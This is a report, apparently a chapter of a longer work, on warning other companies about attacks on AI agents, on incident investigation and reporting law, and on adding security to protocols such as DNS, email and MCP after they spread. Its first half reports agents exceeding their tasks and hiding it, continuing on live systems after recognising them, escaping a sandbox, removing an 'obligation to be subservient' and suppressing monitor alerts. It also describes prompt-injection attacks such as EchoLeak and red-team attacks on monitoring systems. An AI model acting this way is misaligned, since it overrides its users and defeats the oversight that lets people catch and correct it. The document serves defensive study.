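Monitors mostly look for known signs of a threat. Early warning means finding new signs and sharing them before the same threat appears elsewhere. Nichols and colleagues point out that the signatures security tools use to recognise attacks can be brittle, and they expect agents to face threats that need new detection methods.

Suppose a new kind of doctored invoice gets past one company's monitor on Monday. Another company with similar agents will be ready for it on Thursday only if five things happen in between:

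1. Someone at the first company observes something odd, such as a payment nobody can explain.
2. Staff confirm that it was an attack, and not a mistake or an unusual but legitimate order.
3. They describe it in terms that other companies can use.
4. They notify whoever is at risk and whoever can fix the problem.
5. The second company updates its defences, for example with a new rule or a narrower permission, and tests the change.

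A delay at any step can make the warning useless. Hugging Face shut out its attackers in July, but the company and OpenAI took another week to match their evidence.

### Where the first signs come from

A decoy, or honeypot, is a system with no legitimate use that exists to attract intruders. In 1987 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, planted fake files about missile defence. An intruder spent so long on them that telephone engineers could trace the connection to West Germany.

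Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, has since used decoys to look for AI agents among attackers. Its decoy servers contained hidden instructions that a language model would probably follow and a simple program would not, and it measured how quickly each visitor replied. In about three months it recorded more than eight million break-in attempts and identified eight possible AI agents. Decoys can therefore help find a new kind of attacker while it is still rare. Inside a company, a fake finance agent could serve as a tripwire, like the fake credentials described earlier. But a decoy catches only those who come across it, so it would miss a supplier's agent that patiently works out how badly the company needs pumps.

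Companies can also invite friendly attackers, known as red teams, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week test at OpenAI. If one or two people can do this in three weeks, more weaknesses probably remain. These tests were also occasional, while agents change with every new model. Nichols and colleagues want tools that automate the work, because few people have the skills and their knowledge quickly goes out of date.

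Outside researchers sometimes find a flaw without being asked and report it privately to the maker. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw. The public advisories do not explain why the assistant complied, so a company with a different assistant cannot easily tell whether its own has the same weakness.

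AI companies also publish reports on threats they have seen. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and notified affected organisations while it investigated, but it didn't publish the report until two months after the detection. Some security researchers complained that the report had too little technical detail to help them search their own systems.

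In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme for reporting misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months, so some of these warnings may have been months old. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) notes that in one of them an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient".

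One company's disclosure can prompt others to check their own records. Nine days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic published a review of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service, Claude models had reached the live systems of three organisations in six of those runs. That is about one run in 23,500, so reading only a sample would probably have missed them.

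### Working out what happened

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful act does not by itself show that a model is working against its developer, and that researchers who have investigated such behaviour have mostly found benign causes. It proposes following up with "model forensics", an investigation into why the model acted as it did.

In the Anthropic runs, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left a connection open. Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One model, Opus 4.7, continued even after noting that it had probably reached a live system. A warning about these runs would have needed to describe both the configuration error and the model's behavior.

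Finding the cause can take far longer than other companies can safely wait. The first company could send a provisional notice that describes what it saw, how sure it is and what others might do in the meantime, then correct it later. But as with a monitor's alerts, people would stop reading the notices if too many were false.

### A fault that belongs to no product

The main public list of software flaws, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), gives each flaw a number. EchoLeak, for example, is CVE-2025-32711. This works well for flaws in a product, but less well for the earlier example in which a contracts agent and a negotiating agent together leak confidential terms to a supplier.

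| Question | EchoLeak | The leaked contract |
|---|---|---|
| Which product is at fault? | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Neither agent alone |
| Who can fix it? | Microsoft | Whoever connected the two agents |
| Who else is at risk? | Other users of the product | Anyone with a similar combination of permissions and messages |
| How can a company check the fix? | Test the product | Test the whole arrangement again |

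If the agents belong to different companies, there may be nobody who can change the whole arrangement. It is also hard to identify which products are affected. Nichols and colleagues note that security staff use a program's version number to see who is vulnerable, but that an agent is a collection of connected parts and does not always behave the same way. They propose a standard list of components for each agent. That would help with flaws in a component, but the contract could leak even when every component works properly.

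MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by an American non-profit, fits these cases better because it describes methods instead of products. It groups techniques by what the attacker wants to achieve and includes defences and case studies. Two companies that use different software can refer to the same entry on prompt injection and know they mean the same thing. But ATLAS is about attackers, so it has no obvious place for pricing agents that start colluding on their own. The OWASP list covers cascading failures, though only as a broad category.

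To be useful to another company, a description of a harmful interaction would need to give each agent's role and permissions, the order of the messages, the result, and the change that stopped it. Existing incident databases rarely have this information. Ezell and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on news articles, which do not include logs or details of the agents' tools. They also cite research on two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. One followed unexpected braking and the other followed a misidentified stop sign, but a database could easily file both as the same kind of collision.

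Labels can also be misleading. The summary of OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) mentions cybersecurity breaches, but the monitor classified the entry as a "hazard", meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm, because it found no actual harm in the article. A count of "incidents" alone would therefore omit this entry.

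### What investigators need

Ezell and colleagues proposed a method for finding the causes of incidents that involve agents, based on methods from fields such as aviation. They distinguish three kinds of cause, which usually act together:

- System factors come from how people built the agent. They include its training data, training methods, standing instructions and the ordinary software around the model.
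- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a web page that contains a prompt injection.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent did. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a good plan incorrectly. The researchers do not assume that agents think as people do.

In the invoice example, a missing input check would be a system factor, the hidden instruction would be a contextual factor, and the agent's failure to recognise that an outsider wrote the instruction would be a cognitive error. Each suggests a different fix. The categories can overlap, and the researchers advise using whichever helps to find a fix.

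They also recommend which records to put in a report and which to keep in case investigators ask.

| Records | Put in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant parts of the logs, with sensitive data removed | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including written reasoning, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
| System | The exact version, public documentation and harmless settings | Training methods, test results, safeguards and a log of changes |
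| Tools | What each tool is, what it can do and what access it requires | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, and any errors |

Serious cases may also require access to the model itself, so that investigators can rerun the incident.

These records often disappear too soon. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and it had agreements with some customers to store nothing. If a company with a 30-day limit discovered in late July a problem that had begun in May, it would have lost the earliest evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping everything for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation begins or the agent does risky work such as making purchases.

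The proposal is sensible, but nobody has shown that it finds causes more reliably than other methods. Its one case study, EchoLeak, ends with a list of missing information. The proposal also focuses on one agent at a time. If a supplier's agent misled the purchasing agent, the message would be a contextual factor in the buyer's analysis, but the reason for sending it would be in the supplier's records. A shared reference number for each task would help investigators link the two companies' records.

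### METR's call for independent investigations

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them closely.

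The investigators would first establish what happened, including whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, perhaps in a particular training run, and judge whether the company's planned fix would address it. METR wants them to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of that data to see what changes. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

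METR's own review of the Hugging Face attack did not meet this standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had said the review would be brief and not a comprehensive search for root causes. The reviewers also lacked the access to the research model that METR's proposal calls for.

METR based its call partly on 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. It gathered them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something. In five, it took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look.

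The number 44 does not measure how often agents misbehave. METR chose its 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's own documents on its models, but that may mainly reflect how much Anthropic publishes. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. It also used Claude Opus 4.7 to help grade severity, although that model was responsible for seven of the incidents.

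METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in its catalogue. These findings are less reassuring now that OpenAI has reported agents suppressing alerts. The catalogue scores incidents only for overreach and deception, so it does not measure whether several agents made an incident worse.

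### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, a report includes the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Developers can amend a report if they learn more.

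The California State Assembly lists four kinds of incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. Goodwin (2025) adds that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because nobody was killed or injured and it happened during a safety evaluation. But KQED's summary of the law omits the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. The exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit such deception, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. Whether the agents' conduct met the rest of the definition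 is debatable.

The EU's AI Act has two main reporting duties. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models that the Act considers a systemic risk have had to report serious incidents. Article 73 sets a similar duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education. The European Commission had expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then. Under the draft guidance described by AI CERTs, providers would have two days to report a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death, and 15 to report other serious incidents.

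Neither law seems to have a duty designed for faults among several companies' agents. Both place the duty on the developer or provider of a particular model or system. If a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent together caused a loss, each provider might honestly conclude that its own product had worked as intended and not report the loss. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, provided the model materially contributed, but a bad order for pumps would fall far below the threshold. The purchasing company would usually have no duty under SB 53 either. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) counted only two publicly known developers that the law covered, OpenAI and xAI.

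Other companies might not hear about a reported incident in time. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and officials may pass them to other parts of government. The state will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. These may help lawmakers, but they would come too late for a company that could face the same attack next week. Members of the public can also submit reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so a company that uses agents could report a problem voluntarily.

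### Why warnings arrive late or not at all

Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but it limits who can learn from their reports. Ezell and colleagues warn that investigations that use private data may stay with regulators, who may lack the expertise to analyse them. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no US government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They called for a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony.

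One compromise is a members-only group that shares warnings quickly and keeps them private. California pays for its public bodies to join one such group, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Private companies would need an equivalent. In 2025, Nichols and colleagues listed AI-specific sharing of this kind among the field's needs.

Companies may also worry that a report will become evidence against them. Boone reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI refers to the company's own disclosures, including a research report that found models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should publish less. But silence also carries a legal risk, at least once investigators start asking questions, because the state objects to what OpenAI left out as well. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity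 failures* (2026) says the complaint contrasts more than 80 incidents that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators with the 27 it had made public. Lawmakers could encourage early reports by limiting how courts may use them, as long as companies remained liable for the harm itself.

Publishing a new threat can help attackers as well as defenders. With a flaw like EchoLeak, researchers can tell the maker first and publish after the fix. This is harder when the fault lies between several companies' agents, because hundreds of companies may each have to change their own arrangements, and someone would probably leak the details before they finished. The company that first notices the attack could instead publish the defence before the attack. For example, it could advise other companies to confirm any change of bank account by telephone. An attacker would learn little from this advice except that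 the trick is no longer secret.

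## Why is security harder to add after a system has grown?

A company can act on a security warning only if it can still change its agents. Suppose the purchasing company learns that shared credentials are dangerous and decides to give every agent its own. This might take an afternoon with three agents, but with 1,000, some of them set up by people who have since left, staff may not know where all the shared credentials are.

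Nichols and colleagues therefore recommend designing agents with security first. They argue that an attacker needs only one weakness, so defenders have to cover them all, and that starting early should let defenders do this faster and with fewer resources. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements. The internet provides better evidence, because engineers have spent decades adding security to parts of it that were already in wide use.

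### How growth gets in the way

The operators of a small network can replace everything at once. On 1 January 1983 the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, switched its few hundred computers to the protocols the internet still uses. Engineers call such a date a flag day. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) considers flag days impractical or even impossible once many parties have to change. Old and new versions then have to run side by side, perhaps for years, and someone has to maintain both.

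The overlap also makes downgrade attacks possible. Thaler's rule of thumb is that running two protocols doubles the attack surface. The longer the old version stays available, the more new systems people build on it.

Someone also has to go first. Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, examined eight cases and found that a protocol spreads most easily when whoever makes the change also gets the benefit. Security between companies often fails this test. Suppose signed orders protect a buyer and a supplier only if both have the right software. If a share *p* of companies have it, and companies deal with one another at random, then:

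share of pairs protected = p²

Communication between two companies is protected only if both have the security software, so when 10% of companies have it, only 1% of pairs are protected. At 50% adoption, 25% of pairs are protected, and at 90% adoption, 81% are. The first companies to adopt it pay the full cost but get little protection. They also stay exposed to impostors, because they can't refuse unsigned orders while most of their honest customers still send them.

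People come to rely on permissions that were too broad from the start. Suppose a company's purchasing agent can read the whole finance folder, although it needs only the price lists. A year later, another team's weekly forecast depends on a figure that the agent copies from a different file in that folder. When someone narrows the permission, the forecast breaks and the team asks for the old access back. The company has a good reason to refuse, since a compromised agent with broad credentials can reach more as the company's systems grow. But the team will notice the broken forecast before it notices that risk.

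The company may also lack a full list of its agents and credentials, especially if employees run agents on their own laptops. Staff cannot cancel a credential they don't know exists. If they cancel one that looks unused, they may stop a job that runs once a year.

Finally, the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of agents. For *n* agents:

possible pairs = n(n − 1) ÷ 2

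Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents can form 499,500, though most pairs never communicate and so don't need a secure connection. If all messages among 1,000 agents pass through one gateway, staff have to secure only 1,000 connections. But the gateway is much easier to set up before the agents start contacting each other directly, and companies that have never dealt with each other share no gateway.

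### Four late additions to the internet

The internet's main protocols came first and their security came later, in some cases more than a decade later.

| What the protocol does | First published | Main security addition | How far it has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGP chooses routes between networks | 1989 | RPKI, available from 2011 | Signed records covered just over half of IPv4 routes in May 2024 |
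| DNS turns names into numeric addresses | 1983 | DNSSEC, first specified in 1997 | Roughly 4% to 5% of .com names had signatures in 2024 |
| SMTP delivers email | 1982 | SPF (2006), DKIM (2007) and DMARC (2012) | Google and Yahoo have required all three from bulk senders since February 2024 |
| HTTP delivers web pages | 1991 | HTTPS, from about 1995 | 95% to 99% of pages opened in Chrome by about 2020 |

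Networks use BGP to announce which addresses they can reach, and at first other networks accepted these announcements without checking them. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan but accidentally announced to other networks that it was the route to YouTube. Many users around the world lost access for about two hours. RPKI later let the holder of a block of addresses sign a record of which network may announce it, so that other networks can discard announcements that do not match. The signature only helps if other networks check it. Some very large carriers now do, which also protects their customers.

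RPKI checks only which network claims to be the destination, not the route in between. A 2017 standard called BGPsec would have every network along the route add its own signature, but hardly any networks use it. Even if half of them did, a route through four randomly chosen networks would be fully protected only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The same calculation would apply to a delegation chain that crossed four companies.

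DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers so that servers can detect forgeries. The owner of a domain name does the work and takes the risk, since a mistake with the keys can make a website unreachable. In 2021, Slack's attempt to turn on DNSSEC left some of its users unable to connect for about a day. The benefit depends on servers run by other people, which check the signatures for only about a third of internet users. HTTPS has also reduced the benefit, because a browser that reaches the wrong server will usually detect that the server has no valid certificate for the site.

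Existing uses of email made it harder to secure. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a company, DKIM adds a signature, and DMARC lets the company state what receiving servers should do when the checks fail. But people already relied on forwarding and mailing lists, which may resend a message from another server or change its text, so a legitimate message can fail the checks. In 2014, Yahoo told receiving servers to reject any message from a Yahoo address that failed, which disrupted mailing lists across the internet. In 2024, Google and Yahoo made authentication a condition of delivery for bulk senders. Google reported that Gmail users then received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages. Senders had to comply because so many of their recipients used those two services.

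### Why HTTPS did better

Thaler and Aboba note that the early web could not protect credit card numbers in transit and sent some passwords unencrypted, and that security became an issue only after the web had succeeded.

HTTPS had the advantage that nothing between the browser and the website had to change. Nearly all browsers supported it from the mid-1990s, so a shop that turned it on could protect nearly all of its customers the same day. Because browser support was already close to 100%, the share of protected connections in the earlier formula grew with *p* rather than *p*². The shop also had an immediate reason to pay for it, because customers were nervous about sending card numbers.

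Most other sites did not adopt HTTPS for another 20 years. Certificates cost money and took effort to install and renew. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing them free and automatically at the end of 2015, when well under half of the pages people opened in Chrome used HTTPS. The few companies that made almost all browsers used their position to push the remaining sites to switch. They limited some new features to secure pages, and from 2018 Chrome labelled every ordinary HTTP page "Not secure".

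HTTPS is a good example of a late addition that worked, but it took about 25 years. It also guarantees less than people sometimes assume, because a certificate shows only that a browser has reached the site with that name. A fraudster can get one for a fraudulent site, much as an impostor can sign an Agent Card.

Some security measures for agents resemble HTTPS in that they help a company whatever others do, such as narrow permissions, short-lived tokens and an enforcement point in front of its own tools. Verified delegation chains between companies are more like BGPsec, because every party has to take part. The makers of agent frameworks could encourage adoption as the browser companies did, for example by blocking unauthenticated tools by default. Their frameworks currently leave such checks to the developer.

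### Do late fixes always cost more?

Software engineers widely believe that a mistake becomes much more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. A well-known chart from 1981 shows the cost of a fix in large projects rising about a hundredfold before the software reaches its users.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested the belief that mistakes take more time to fix the longer they stay in a project. They used data from 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had recorded when each mistake entered the project, when they removed it and how many minutes they worked. In the great majority of comparisons, mistakes that stayed longer did not take significantly more time to fix. The researchers also found that most writers who repeated the belief relied on a few old studies. One earlier report listed nine sources for it, only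 one of which used data from real projects.

This is a reason not to assume that the retrofit argument always holds. It also suggests that if staff find a mistake in the reading sub-agent just before launch, the repair won't necessarily be ruinous.

The result applies less well to systems already in use. Developers made all the fixes before delivery, about a quarter of the fixes concerned only documentation, and a typical project lasted about two months and had six or seven people. Every project used the same development method, which relies heavily on early reviews and is promoted by the employer of two of the researchers. Menzies and colleagues argue that the method is too modest a change to have removed the effect. Still, their data measure how long developers worked on a fix, whereas the hard part with DNSSEC or BGPsec is getting thousands of organisations to adopt it.

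Evidence on larger projects is mixed. Participants from Toshiba and IBM in one series of workshops said that fixing a mistake after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, as fixing it early, but nobody else can check those figures. In a million-line missile defence system, the cost of fixing mistakes rose only slowly. The engineer Barry Boehm, who drew the 1981 chart, attributed this to the team's effort to remove risks from the overall design at the start. If Boehm was right, a company should settle early how its agents connect and who can authorise what, and can leave many smaller flaws until later.

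Security changes can be slow even within one company that controls all its systems. Nichols and colleagues cite a survey of 4,000 IT companies in which only 18% had adopted every element of zero trust, an approach that dates from about 2010. Many of the others had probably adopted some elements.

For such changes, Thaler advises finding out what people already use, explaining what each party gains, setting conditions for moving to the next stage, and planning for failure. To narrow its agents' permissions, the purchasing company could first run the enforcement point for a month without blocking anything, and record which permissions each agent uses. A month's record would miss yearly jobs, so staff would still need to ask about those. The company could then remove the unused permissions from a few agents and keep a quick way to restore them. The operators who tested the new internet protocol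 IPv6 on a single day in 2011 planned to switch it off that evening, and some left it on because nothing had gone wrong.

### Five versions of MCP in under two years

MCP is a test case for this argument in agent systems. Its first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), did not cover authentication or authorisation, and left applications and servers to agree on their own methods. A server running on the user's own computer could take its credentials from local settings, so the omission mattered much more once people connected agents to services over the internet.

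| Version | Main change to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None in the core specification |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth |
| June 2025 | Applications must name the server that each token is for, so that a malicious server cannot obtain tokens meant for another |
| November 2025 | Applications can request further permissions one step at a time |
| July 2026 | Applications must check which authorisation server answered them, if the answer includes its name |

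The security framework in Model Context Protocol (2025) came less than five months after the protocol's first release, whereas the first security specification for DNS came 14 years after DNS was introduced. A small group of maintainers controls the MCP specification and its main software kits, which makes adding security much easier.

The maintainers also had to hurry, because monthly downloads of those kits quadrupled in the first seven months of 2026 (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). In the July version, they made changes that broke existing software, such as removing the exchange of messages that opened each connection. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that the new design needed "a clean break" and that the maintainers did not expect to make such breaks often.

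Some of the July changes turned earlier advice into rules. A server may now ask the user a question only while it is working on a request from that user's application, which prevents unsolicited prompts. Servers must also reject a request if the tool named in its header differs from the one named in its body. Otherwise, a gateway might approve one tool while the server ran another.

Keeping a system compatible with existing servers can weaken a security fix. An MCP application often deals with many authorisation servers, and a malicious one may trick it into handing over a login code issued by a legitimate one. The application can prevent this by checking that the server named in the reply is the one it meant to contact. A standard for including that name has existed since 2022, but many servers don't yet include it, so Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) only recommends that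 they do. If a server leaves out its name and has not announced that it supports the check, the application skips the check. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version.

The overlap that Thaler described occurs here too. Since 2025 an application has been able to register itself automatically with an authorisation server it has never dealt with before. The maintainers now prefer a method in which the application's name is a web address where the server can read its description. The old method still works, and under a new policy a feature must stay for at least twelve months after the maintainers mark it for removal. The policy protects developers from sudden changes, but it normally slows the removal of unsafe features.

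Another rule that avoids disruption lets permissions accumulate. When an application needs another permission, it requests a new token that covers both that permission and the ones it requested before, so that earlier work doesn't fail. A purchasing agent that ran for months could end up with every permission it had ever needed, unless somebody trimmed the list.

A new rule protects nobody until developers implement it. In January, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November 2025 version, which was then only two months old. In September, WorkOS (2026) wrote that developers still widely omitted the June 2025 rule about naming the server a token is for. WorkOS sells login software, so it benefits if developers think this is hard to get right.

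Authorisation remains optional in MCP, and a survey that Dantuluri and Sundi cite found many public servers with no authentication. Some may not need it, for example if they only provide weather forecasts. But MCP's history suggests that a small group can add security to a specification quickly and still have trouble getting everyone to use it.

### Adapt old standards or write new ones?

Standards for agent permissions are at an earlier stage, and several groups are still writing them while companies already run the systems they would govern. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), a guide by a consultant on identity standards, compares three of the proposals. One is the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), which an IETF working group on identity for running programs is developing. The other two are both called AAuth but were developed independently. Dick Hardt,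 who edited the main OAuth standard, wrote one, and the OpenID Foundation is drawing on it in its own work. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White wrote the other, which would extend OAuth.

Because the name is shared, a buyer and a supplier could each promise to support "AAuth" and then find that their agents cannot work together.

The main argument for adapting OAuth is that it is already deployed. It is nearly 20 years old, developers know it, and companies have software to issue and check its tokens. Thaler and Aboba's cases suggest that existing deployment matters more than elegant design, because protocols spread when one party can adopt them without waiting for others. The purchasing company's bank might receive an OAuth extension in a routine update, but it would need a business reason to install a new system.

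Adaptation can go wrong when the old standard has no way to express the new idea. Thaler observes that software can often translate between two formats, but almost never between two meanings. Suppose the purchasing agent asks for a token with a new kind of limit, such as "no more than two further hand-overs". Under OAuth's rules, authorisation servers ignore parts of a request that they do not recognise. An old server could therefore issue a token without the limit, giving the agent more permission than anyone intended. A new protocol could require every server to understand the limit or refuse the request.

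OAuth was also developed around a person who uses an app and approves its access. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the IETF's OAuth group held a series of meetings in September 2026 on whether some of the standard's old assumptions still hold, partly because agents now act with less direct human involvement. One proposal would give OAuth another way to tie a token to its holder, although DPoP already does this. If the group accepts it, developers at the two ends of a connection may choose different methods.

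For the next few years, adapting existing protocols seems the better choice inside a company and between companies that already use OAuth. The case for a new protocol is stronger when strangers first make contact, since there is less existing software to preserve. It is too early to judge either choice. Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting five to ten years before deciding whether a protocol has failed, and MCP, the older of the two main agent protocols, is only two years old.

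### The danger of deciding too early

Setting a full set of security rules at the start is also risky, because early designers often guess wrong about what people will need. Thaler gives the example of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. Its designers included a "security" field without a clear enough idea of how anyone would use it, and this caused problems later. The first version of DNSSEC was too cumbersome for a network as large as the internet, and engineers had to replace it in 2005.

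Something similar happened with MCP, which added an experimental feature for long-running tasks in November 2025. Real use soon revealed so many problems that the maintainers redesigned the feature and moved it out of the core specification. Developers who had used the first version had to rewrite their software. The maintainers could still make this change because the feature was new and labeled experimental.

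Security added too early may also go unused. Thaler and Aboba concluded that security has little effect on whether a protocol succeeds at first, partly because attackers take an interest only once it has many users. A team that spent two years securing an agent protocol might lose users to a team that released a simple, insecure one in two months. Thaler and Aboba's eight selected cases cannot establish a general rule, but MCP also spread rapidly without an authorisation scheme.

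Imperfect security that people can use at once may be a better start. SSH, which lets people control a computer remotely, normally accepts an unfamiliar computer's key the first time and warns the user if the key later changes. Experts criticised this "leap of faith" because an impostor could be present from the first connection. Users liked it because they did not have to set up a key server first, and SSH spread. Its first version was open to interception, but the second version fixed this. The purchasing agent could likewise accept a new supplier's key on first contact, check that it stays the same, and keep the first orders small.

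Wi-Fi's first encryption scheme, WEP, spread quickly too, because any household or office could turn it on without waiting for others. It was badly flawed and nobody could repair it, but the wider Wi-Fi standard had room for a replacement. Thaler and Aboba found that a protocol can survive security flaws if its designers can still extend it, while flaws in a protocol with little room for change tend to be fatal. Even a protocol designed to be extended may not be fixable in practice, because developers sometimes leave out the parts of a standard that allow changes to save money or gain speed.

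A company can prepare for later security changes without knowing which standard will be widely adopted. It can give each agent its own identity, set an expiry date on every credential, and keep a list of the agents it has running. It can also send all traffic with suppliers through one gateway, so that when a supplier adopts a new protocol, staff update the gateway instead of 1,000 agents. However, the gateway then becomes an attractive target for attackers.
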